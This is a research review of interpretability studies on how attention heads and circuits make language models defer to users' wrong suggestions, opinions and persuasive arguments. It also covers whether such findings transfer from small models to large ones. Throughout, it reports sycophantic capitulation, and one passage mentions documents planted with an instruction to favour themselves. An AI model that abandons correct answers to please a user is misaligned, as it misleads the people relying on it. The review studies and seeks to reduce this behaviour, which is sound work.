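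Gupta and colleagues divide the heads into readers, which attend mostly to the letter that the cue suggests, and writers, which reverse many flips when patched but attend mostly to other tokens. They tested in only one model, Gemma 2 2B, whether the readers pass the suggestion to the writers. Patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 flips, but only one when the writers' outputs were held fixed. Patching three random heads from the same layers had a similar effect, reversing 10 flips, but only 3 with the writers fixed. The writers therefore pass on information from many heads, and the readers have no special role in that test.

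The result also applies mostly to multiple-choice questions. When models answered trivia questions in their own words, patching the circuit reversed 16 per cent of the flips in Gemma 2 2B and 7 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, patching random heads reversed almost as many.

### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

A head that matters for a flip could be carrying the user's opinion or whatever answer the model is about to give. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, distinguished these possibilities with a control prompt that contains no opinion but swaps the letters of the right option and a wrong one. The model's answer changes from D to B, for example, because B now labels the right text. Heads that matter both in this control and after a user's opinion help produce answers generally. Heads that matter only after an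 opinion probably carry the opinion.

In Llama 3.1 8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, the answer appears at the last token from layer 17 onward. The user's opinion begins to have an effect there around layer 12. Chen and colleagues call the important heads in the earlier layers opinion heads and those in the later layers answer retrieval heads. Patching four opinion heads reduced sycophantic answers from 100 to 13.5 per cent on questions where the opinion had always changed the answer. The signal was spread over more heads in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

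The opinion heads do more than copy a letter. Chen and colleagues replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with a description that shared no words with the option, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. Eight of the ten most important early heads stayed the same, as they also did for trivia questions without options. Gupta and colleagues' circuit had only a weak effect on such questions, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. That circuit includes later heads that may deal specifically with option letters, and Chen and colleagues compared how heads rank across formats, not the share of flips they reverse.

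Opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to an option. Chen and colleagues copied a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one and measured whether the first question's wrong answer became more likely. Outputs from answer retrieval heads made that answer substantially more likely. Outputs from opinion heads had only about a fifth of that effect, which makes sense if they encode something like "the answer the user named" and the original prompt is needed to identify that answer.

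Objections that name no alternative answer involve mostly different early heads. When the user wrote only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of the ten most important early heads in Llama matched those for a named alternative. Several of the others carried information about the model's original answer, and Chen and colleagues think they suppress it. Gupta and colleagues' results for a similar objection are consistent with this. Patching their circuit reversed 44 per cent of the abandoned answers in Llama, entirely because of the writers, and 75 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. Deference and capitulation may therefore share the later heads that produce the answer but use partly different early heads, which would help explain how one can be present in a base model while the other appears only after post-training.

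### Persuasive text redirects attention

To test what happens when a user also gives reasons, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, placed a misleading argument before factual questions and patched the attention heads of four models. A few heads in the middle layers again accounted for most of the effect. The most important one in Llama 3, head 24 of layer 17, has the same layer and head number as the main writer that Gupta and colleagues found in its successor, Llama 3.1. Both teams studied OLMo 2 7B, and they identified the same head there.

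Sun and colleagues call these heads "decision heads", but found that they mostly copy the option they attend to. The outputs of Llama 3's main decision head cluster around four points, one for each letter, arranged like the corners of a triangular pyramid. An argument that persuades the model moves the output from one corner to another. Restoring only the head's attention to what it had been without the argument raised the probability of the right answer by 42 percentage points, while restoring its whole output raised it by 47. Nearly 90 per cent of the head's effect therefore comes from where it attends.

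An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each earlier token, and gives token $j$ a weight proportional to $e^{q\cdot k_j}$. Sun and colleagues found that a single number in each option's vector largely determines how well its key matches the query. Because the weight grows exponentially with this match score, a moderate change in the scores can produce a sudden jump between answers. Suppose the scores are 4 for the right option, 1 for the argument's target and 0 for the other two. The right option then receives 92 per cent of the attention among the four. If the argument lowers its score to 2 and raises the target's to 4, the target receives 85 per cent.

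The scores change because other heads, in earlier layers, attend to keywords in the argument and alter the options' vectors. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the opinion affects the last token, which supplies the query. The two findings are compatible because a head's attention depends on both the query and the options' vectors. A named opinion may change the query, while an argument changes how well each option matches it.

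### What post-training changes inside the model

Post-training does not seem to have built these heads, because replacing their weights with those of the base model did not reduce deference. Gupta and colleagues copied the query and output weights of six heads from the Llama 3.1 base model into Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning. Tülu 3 chose the suggested wrong option on 80 per cent of the test prompts before the copying and on 81 to 82 per cent after it. The result was similar in Gemma 2 2B.

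Copying the first twelve layers from the tuned model into the base model raised the base model's rate from 21 to 90 per cent, so copying can change behaviour in this setup. But the six heads copied from the base model into the tuned model still receive vectors from tuned layers, so that experiment shows only that the difference doesn't lie in those heads' weights.

Chen and colleagues compared the heads' effects in the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. An effect of 1 means that patching one head fully restores the original answer's lead.

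| Ten strongest heads | Average effect, base | Average effect, tuned | Among the top ten in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion heads | 0.051 | 0.116 | 7 |
| Answer retrieval heads | 0.117 | 0.118 | 9 |

Answer retrieval is almost identical in the base and tuned models, but the opinion heads have more than twice the effect after tuning. Most of these heads already existed in the base model. The tuned model received its prompts in chat format and the base model in plain text, so the format could account for part of the increase.

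The last stage of training allows a closer comparison, because the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning are very similar. In both Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, cues have a larger effect after that stage. Gupta and colleagues ran each checkpoint with the attention patterns that the other one produced on the same prompt, but only in the six layers just below the first reader. Everything else in the model stayed the same. They measured how far this moved the cue's effect toward the other checkpoint's level:

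$$M=\frac{s_{\text{swapped}}-s_{\text{own}}}{s_{\text{other}}-s_{\text{own}}}.$$

For example, suppose a cue raises the wrong option's probability by 40 points in the earlier checkpoint and by 46 in the later one. If the cue raises it by 44.4 points when the earlier checkpoint is given the later one's attention, the swap reproduces 4.4 of the 6 points of change, so $M$ is 0.73. For user suggestions, the measured values were 0.72 and 0.73 in Tülu 3 and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo 2, depending on which checkpoint received the swap. Attention in these six layers can therefore account for most of the change, though the change was small, about 6 points in a related experiment.

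The first control experiment in Tülu 3 failed because two random sets of layers moved the effect by 63 to 74 per cent, as much as the chosen six. Both sets happened to include layer 17, which contains the main writer, and swapping that layer alone moved the effect by 64 to 68 per cent. Gupta and colleagues then tested 20 new random sets in each model that excluded every layer linked to the circuit, and each set moved the effect by less than 30 per cent. They noticed the role of layer 17 only after seeing the first results, and on the same questions, so that part of the explanation needs a new test.

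The team also swapped queries, keys and values (the information a head passes on) one at a time. Swapping queries moved the effect most in both models, by 54 to 57 per cent in OLMo 2 and by 46 to 50 per cent in Tülu 3. Increasing only the readers' attention to the cue had no such result in Tülu 3. Reinforcement learning seems to change the queries across a broad group of middle layers more than it changes the readers themselves.

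### Shared heads, separate directions

In a July 2026 study of seven kinds of cue, Gupta and colleagues concluded that the biases do not share one internal representation, which seems hard to reconcile with a shared circuit. For each bias, they computed a direction that represents following the cue. They did this by averaging a model's vectors over prompts where it followed the cue and subtracting the average over prompts where it did not.

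The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The directions for four of the biases, including the user's suggestion and the wrongly labelled example, had an average cosine of 0.63 in Qwen2.5 7B but only 0.07 in Llama 3.1 8B. A user's suggestion and a false earlier answer attributed to the model both give the model an answer it could repeat, yet their directions had a cosine of −0.25 in Llama.

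Heads and directions are different kinds of thing. A head is a part of the network, and it can write a different vector for every prompt. The July directions come from the combined output of everything up to a given layer, including whatever is peculiar to each kind of prompt. Suppose two biases have a common part of length 1 and each also has a separate part of length 2, with all these parts perpendicular. The cosine between the two directions is then

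$$\frac{1}{1^2+2^2}=0.2,$$

even though removing the common part would weaken both biases.

The steering results fit this explanation. In Llama, Gupta and colleagues corrected 29 per cent of the flipped answers by subtracting a bias's own direction. Subtracting another bias's direction corrected 22 per cent on average, and subtracting a random direction corrected less than 1 per cent. The directions' effects therefore overlap much more than one would expect from their cosines.

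Averaging may also remove the signal that the shared heads carry. In Sun and colleagues' pyramid, a change from B to D is the exact opposite of a change from D to B. If right and wrong answers are spread evenly over the letters, the average outputs for flipped and resisted prompts both lie at the centre of the pyramid. Their difference is zero, even if the head determined every answer. Patching avoids this because it restores a separate vector for each question. This may be one reason patching eight heads reverses 69 to 92 per cent of flips, whereas subtracting a fixed direction in the July study reversed only 7 to 20 per cent, at strengths that left at least 90 per cent of the resisted answers correct.

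### Ignoring cues has a cost

If a few heads carry a user's wrong answer, a developer could make the model attend to it less. Gupta and colleagues tried this in Gemma 2 2B by multiplying the attention to the user's sentence by a factor between 0 and 1 and increasing the remaining weights to make up the difference. Without this change, the model chose the suggested option 71 per cent of the time even when the user admitted to knowing nothing about the topic and being almost certainly wrong, compared with 14 per cent when the user's sentence was left out.

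When the prompt included the plain suggestion "I think the answer is X", reducing the model's attention to those words by 90 per cent lowered the share of wrong suggestions it followed from 84 to 31 per cent. When the suggestion was right, the same cut lowered accuracy from 98 to 67 per cent, and cutting attention to zero lowered it to 57 per cent. The 90 per cent cut thus removed about three quarters of both the harm from wrong suggestions and the benefit from right ones. In a smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B, it removed 85 per cent of the harm and 60 per cent of the benefit. The method also requires knowing which words are the cue.

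Disabling opinion heads may have the same drawback. In Llama, disabling a single head raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when the prompt included a wrong opinion, and lowered it by at most 6 when the prompt included no opinion. But Chen and colleagues tested only wrong opinions, so these figures don't show how much less the model would benefit from correct ones.

Sun and colleagues instead trained a small correction to the keys of the decision heads. On factual questions, it raised accuracy under misleading arguments by 12 to 41 points and left at least 95 per cent of the correct answers to ordinary prompts unchanged. It had larger side effects in a second task, where the model chose the best of four web documents and one of them contained an instruction to favour it. With the correction, the model chose that document 29 to 47 points less often, but 18 to 32 per cent of its choices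 also changed when no document contained an instruction.

A correction that preserves good advice has to distinguish it from bad advice. Gupta and colleagues cite a method by He and others that lowers attention to the user's pressure and raises attention to supporting material in the prompt. The method makes models better at changing their answers in response to that material, but it still suppresses the user's stated answer when the user is right.

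## Whether findings in small models hold in large ones

Most of the evidence on heads and circuits comes from models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, while some current assistants have hundreds of billions. The claim that a finding from a small model transfers to a large one can mean four things:

- The behaviour persists. For example, the large model also answers A too often.
- The same kind of computation produces the behaviour, such as an MLP layer that raises the logit of A regardless of the options.
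- The large model has components that correspond to particular heads or MLP layers in the small one.
- The same intervention works, so an edit that removes the bias from the small model also removes it from the large one.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. All four GPT-2 models tend to choose A, but Li and Gao found different MLP vectors behind this preference at each size. Components can also remain when the behaviour becomes rarer. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 assistants share a base model but had different post-training. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that sycophancy was about ten times rarer in Llama 3.3, although the attention heads linked to it were still in place.

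Removing the same kind of component can also have different effects in different models. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "B" followed "A" earlier in a text, they make "B" more likely after the next "A". In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing the six top-ranked heads destroyed 95 per cent of this ability in a model with 124 million parameters but only 43 per cent in one with 410 million. The larger model lost the ability only after the researchers searched all its heads again and removed 11. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of what models gained from repetition.

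Researchers can also transfer an intervention between models without matching their components. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes how to carry a steering direction from a small model to a larger one in the same family. The researchers run the same text through both models, fit a linear map from the small model's vectors to the larger model's, and apply that map to the direction. *VERS* (2026) used a similar method to carry a direction from Qwen3-1.7B to larger Qwen3 models, with up to 235 billion parameters. The direction shortened the reasoning and reduced expressions of doubt at every size tested. Each larger model needed its own map and steering strength.

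A tool for describing the small model's vectors in words transferred less well to the larger models. Vectors rebuilt from its descriptions kept 63 per cent of the original variation in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only 33 to 39 per cent in the 8- and 30-billion-parameter models.

### Five ways in which components can correspond

Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so researchers need another way to match them between models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond. They might perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, or emerge at the same point in training. They might also relate to other components in the same way, as when one head always uses the output of another kind of head, or their weights or outputs might have a similar geometric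 arrangement. Trott treats a shared function as the minimum requirement and the other four as further grounds for confidence.

Trott tested two of these, timing and position, on heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine training runs, each with a different random starting point. The heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve explained 95 per cent of the variation in their development across all 36 models. Their position was less predictable. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the test doesn't show that they contribute to predictions in the same way across models.

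In the research on persuasion, the main decision head in Llama 3 and the main writer in Llama 3.1 are both head 24 of layer 17. Independently trained models would rarely match so exactly, which suggests that these two share much of their training. The match therefore gives little reason to expect a similar head at that position in another model family.

### A 70-billion-parameter test in 2023

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, converts the answer it has identified for a multiple-choice question into the matching letter. They couldn't have used the smaller Chinchilla models, whose scores on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU were too low.

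| Chinchilla model | Accuracy scored by letter (%) | Accuracy scored by option text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25 | 27 |
| 7B | 26 | 32 |
| 70B | 68 | 65 |

The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model had learned some of the answers but couldn't give their letters. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B base model scores 52.8 per cent on the same test. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that multiple-choice questions were rare in Chinchilla's training data.

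Three standard methods worked at this size. Lieberum and colleagues estimated each component's direct contribution to the right letter's logit, examined where the important heads attend, and patched components with their outputs from other prompts. They found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80 per cent of the positive direct contributions. When they patched all 45 with outputs from a second question, the model mostly gave the second question's letter. They wrote in a LessWrong post that "nothing fundamentally broke at scale", although the engineering was laborious.

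Some attention heads carried information about the correct option's text to the end of the prompt. Later "correct letter" heads used this information to attend to the matching letter and raise its logit. Other heads attended mostly to one fixed letter, regardless of the correct answer. These heads could be checked for letter bias, but the study did not investigate this.

Working out what the correct letter heads compute was harder than finding them. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance, and guessed that these dimensions represent "Nth item in a list". The compressed version still worked when they changed the punctuation between the options, but it recovered only a third to a half of the performance when they replaced A to D with random letters such as O, E, B and P. With the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly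 and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The explanation was therefore partly specific to the letters A to D.

A circuit can fail on changed inputs in newer models too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit Llama 3.1 8B uses for arithmetic with three numbers also worked for problems with two, but the circuit for two numbers did not work for problems with three. If a circuit doesn't always generalise within one model, researchers have even less reason to assume that it will generalise to another.

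Similar geometry in two models is weak evidence that they share a mechanism. Chinchilla's keys for the four letters form a triangular pyramid, as do the outputs of the decision head that Sun and colleagues found in Llama 3. But any head that separates four options equally well will produce such a pyramid, because four points at equal distances from one another always form one. The two heads also differ in what they attend to, which is the letters in Chinchilla and the options themselves in Llama 3.

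### Attention design and the spread of circuits

Circuits would be harder to study in large models if they involved more heads as models grew. *Architecture, Not Scale* tests whether they do in three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, each attention head has its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share them.

The paper counts how many heads must be removed, starting with the most important, to cut a model's performance by 80 per cent. In one task, a sentence describes one person giving something to another, and the model has to complete it with the recipient's name. The other tasks are continuing repeated sequences and recalling facts that every tested model in the family gets right.

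| Model | Naming the recipient | Repeated sequences | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The counts don't rise steadily with size in either family, and the Qwen2.5 circuits are much more concentrated than the Pythia circuits. (For Qwen2.5-0.5B on facts, the paper's text gives eight heads instead of one.) But comparing only two families can't show that attention design causes the difference, because, as the paper acknowledges, Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe.

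The counts may also exaggerate the concentration. Removing one shared set of keys and values in a Qwen2.5 model disrupts six or seven heads at once. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive head for both names and facts is in the first layer, where damage could affect everything the model does. The controls removed heads from other layers, so they can't rule out this broader damage.

Results on misleading cues also suggest that attention design isn't decisive. Patching eight heads reversed most flips in Qwen2.5 7B but fewer than half in Qwen2.5 14B, even though both use grouped-query attention.

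### Predicting a large model's circuit from a small one

In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues try to avoid searching the larger model. They start with a list $s$ of how important each head and MLP layer is to a task in the small model. A learned matrix $W$ converts it into a weight between 0 and 1 for each component $j$ of the large model:

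$$m_j = \sigma\big((sW)_j\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into that range. The large model then processes a corrupted prompt, one altered so that it no longer leads to the right answer. Each component's output is replaced by the mixture

$$m_j\,A_j^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_j)\,A_j^{\text{corrupt}}.$$

Training adjusts $W$ until restoring a few components brings back the output for the original prompt. To test whether the mapping generalises, the researchers can train $W$ on five tasks and apply it to a sixth.

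The table gives their best results for multiple-choice questions. The score measures how well the chosen components preserve the model's behaviour, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of the improvement over a random mapping that the predicted circuit achieves.

| Models | Random mapping | Predicted circuit | Circuit found directly | Improvement recovered |
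|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues instead divide the predicted circuit's score by the score of the circuit found directly, which gives 28 to 33 per cent for the Qwen2.5 pairs. A random mapping would score 22 to 25 per cent by that measure, so there was very little transfer in Qwen2.5.

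The researchers conclude that transfer weakens as the difference in model size grows, but the evidence on this task is less clear. The predicted circuit for Llama 3 8B scored about as well as the one for the 3-billion-parameter model, but its recovery was lower because direct search worked twice as well on the larger model. The 1-billion-parameter model was also a slightly better guide to the 8B model than the 3-billion-parameter one. These results come from six pairs among six models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, and the multiple-choice test set had only 50 questions.

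The successful transfer from the 1-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion-parameter model seems to depend on information from the smaller model. Scrambling the smaller model's importance scores lowered the result from 0.48 to 0.27. Matching components by relative depth alone gave 0.25, no better than a random mapping.

### Sycophancy circuits in models of different sizes

Unlike these two studies, *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) examined a bias. It compared how five Qwen models respond to true and false claims from a user. The separation in the table is the difference, in logits, in how strongly a model favours "No" over "Yes". The layout ratio compares the last MLP layer's contribution to that choice with the contribution of earlier layers. A high ratio means that much of the decision is made in the last layer.

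| Model | Separation | Layout ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2.59 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.42 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.09 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.72 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19.34 | 0.23 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that resistance to sycophancy increases with size, while the layout of the circuit depends mainly on the post-training recipe. Resistance rises with size in both generations that have two models in the table, but the two 4-billion-parameter models differ in resistance by a factor of two, so size isn't the only influence. The conclusion about layout is weaker, because the ratio barely changes between the two Qwen3.5 models but falls from 1.06 to 0.23 between the two Qwen2.5 models, even though those also belong to the same generation. Comparing five models that differ in both size and recipe isn't enough to separate the two effects.

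The team also located the relevant MLP units, called neurons, in each model and removed them. Removing 20 neurons from Qwen3.5-2B lowered capitulation from 36.7 per cent to zero on 30 questions. In Qwen3-4B, removing 50 lowered it from 60 to 16.7 per cent.

As a side effect, removing only ten neurons from the smaller, 2-billion-parameter model lowered the share of users' false claims that it corrected from 51.5 per cent to zero. The neurons seem to produce responses that question whatever has just been stated, whether that is the user's false claim or the model's own correct answer. Doubling their output raised the share to 88 per cent in this model, but only from 49 to 63 per cent in Qwen3-4B.

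Pandey studied twelve models from five developers, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The attention heads Pandey examined carry a signal that a statement is false, and silencing them in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent. Chen and colleagues instead disabled heads that carry the user's view in Llama 3.1 8B, which made the model more accurate when the user gave a wrong opinion. Switching off "sycophancy heads" could therefore make a model better or worse, depending on what those heads do.

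Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages was informative in models of up to 7 billion parameters but not at 70 billion, where Pandey thinks other heads can take over. Removing a direction linked to sycophancy from the model's vectors still had an effect at that size, raising sycophancy by 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B. A failed test on a few heads in a large model may therefore mean only that other heads can substitute for them.

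### What small models are good for

The strongest argument for studying small models is that they require less computation. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, while Chinchilla has 5,120, and the number of possible connections between heads grows much faster than the number of heads. Pandey could trace individual connections in Gemma 2 2B, but this took too much computation in Llama 3.3 70B, where Pandey could measure only the heads' direct effects on the output. Small models also take little enough computation to train repeatedly, which made Trott's comparison of 36 models possible.

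Findings in small models can also suggest what to look for in large ones. Pandey found that in Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the 15 heads most important for sycophancy were also among the 15 most important for distinguishing true from false statements. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 72 heads for each task had 57 in common. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40 to 87 per cent, whereas chance would produce about one shared head per model. Pandey compared the two tasks within each model, so the results show that the overlap recurs across models but do not match heads in one model to heads in another.

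Steering directions may be the most practical thing to transfer from small models to larger ones. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI companies should have to release small versions of their models, cites experiments by Oozeer and others on seven behaviours, including sycophancy. Directions from small models usually came within 5 to 10 per cent of the success of directions computed in the larger model.

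However, small models aren't always simpler to control. *Failure by Interference* (2025) reports that steering the important heads helped models with more than a billion parameters to balance brackets, but did not consistently help smaller ones. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), researchers added a vector to GPT-2 Small to make it name a country's capital. The model named a capital in all 120 tests, but almost never the right one. Vectors made the same way for Gemma 2 did not behave like this.

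Training can also affect small and large models in opposite ways. Instruction tuning, for example, can make small models easier to sway and large ones harder to sway, so researchers who test only small models may draw the wrong conclusion about large ones.

### From GPT-2's preference for A to a current assistant

A researcher who knows that a single MLP vector in layer 20 of GPT-2 Medium strongly favours the answer A might suspect that Qwen3-235B has a letter bias for the same reason. The researcher could test every step of this inference because Qwen3-235B's weights are public. For a closed model such as GPT-5.2, outsiders could test only whether the bias is present.

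The researcher first has to measure the bias in chat format, so that the assistant can answer, and check that the letter with the highest logit is the one it writes. Li and colleagues found a much smaller spread in Qwen3-235B when it reasoned before answering, so the bias may matter little to users who let it reason. The spread doesn't identify the favoured letter. If it is C, a vector that favours the word "a" can't explain the bias. Shuffling the letters would show whether the preference is for a letter or a place in the list.

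The researcher could then test whether the same kind of computation is responsible. GPT-2 preferred A even when the options were random words, so the researcher could give the assistant equally meaningless options and shuffle them. If the assistant still favours the same letter, some component probably raises that letter regardless of the options' content. If the preference disappears, it may depend on how the assistant compares meaningful options, and the GPT-2 explanation becomes less likely.

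Researchers then have to locate the components again. By relative depth, layer 20 of 24 corresponds to roughly layer 80 of 94 in Qwen3-235B, but matching layers this way did no better than chance in Shao and colleagues' experiments. It is better to measure how much every head and MLP layer favours the letter on half of the questions, and keep the other half for testing. Because Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, the responsible components may also differ from question to question.

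An intervention should only remove the suspected components' support for the favoured letter, whereas Li and Gao's edit also added support for the right answer. Researchers should then compare the result with that of the same edit on random components from the same layers.

Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, tested whether removing selected attention heads makes two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters less likely to favour one social group over another. When Alam removed random heads instead, the share of unfair answers ranged from 64 to 100 per cent. Comparing the selected heads with a single random set could therefore make the same result look like a success or a failure, so Alam used ten random sets per model.

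Alam also checked that each edit changed the model's output at all, because in an early run the code had removed nothing, without reporting an error, and the outcome looked like a genuine null result. Damage to the model can also look like an improvement. One edit seemed to reduce unfair answers by 12.7 percentage points, but it had made 31 per cent of the responses impossible to classify.

Sun and colleagues' correction for persuasion passed stricter tests. Corrections trained on random attention heads in the same layers had almost no effect, and reversing the real correction lowered accuracy by 31 to 42 points.

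Finally, the researcher has to check how the edit affects accuracy. Suppose the assistant gets 90 per cent of questions right when the answer is at A and 80 per cent when it is at B, C or D. If an edit lowers the figure for A to 80 per cent and leaves the others unchanged, the spread falls from 10 points to zero, but only because the assistant has lost correct answers at A. Average accuracy falls from 82.5 to 80 per cent. If the edit had removed a preference for A, the assistant should now get right some of the questions it had wrongly answered A.
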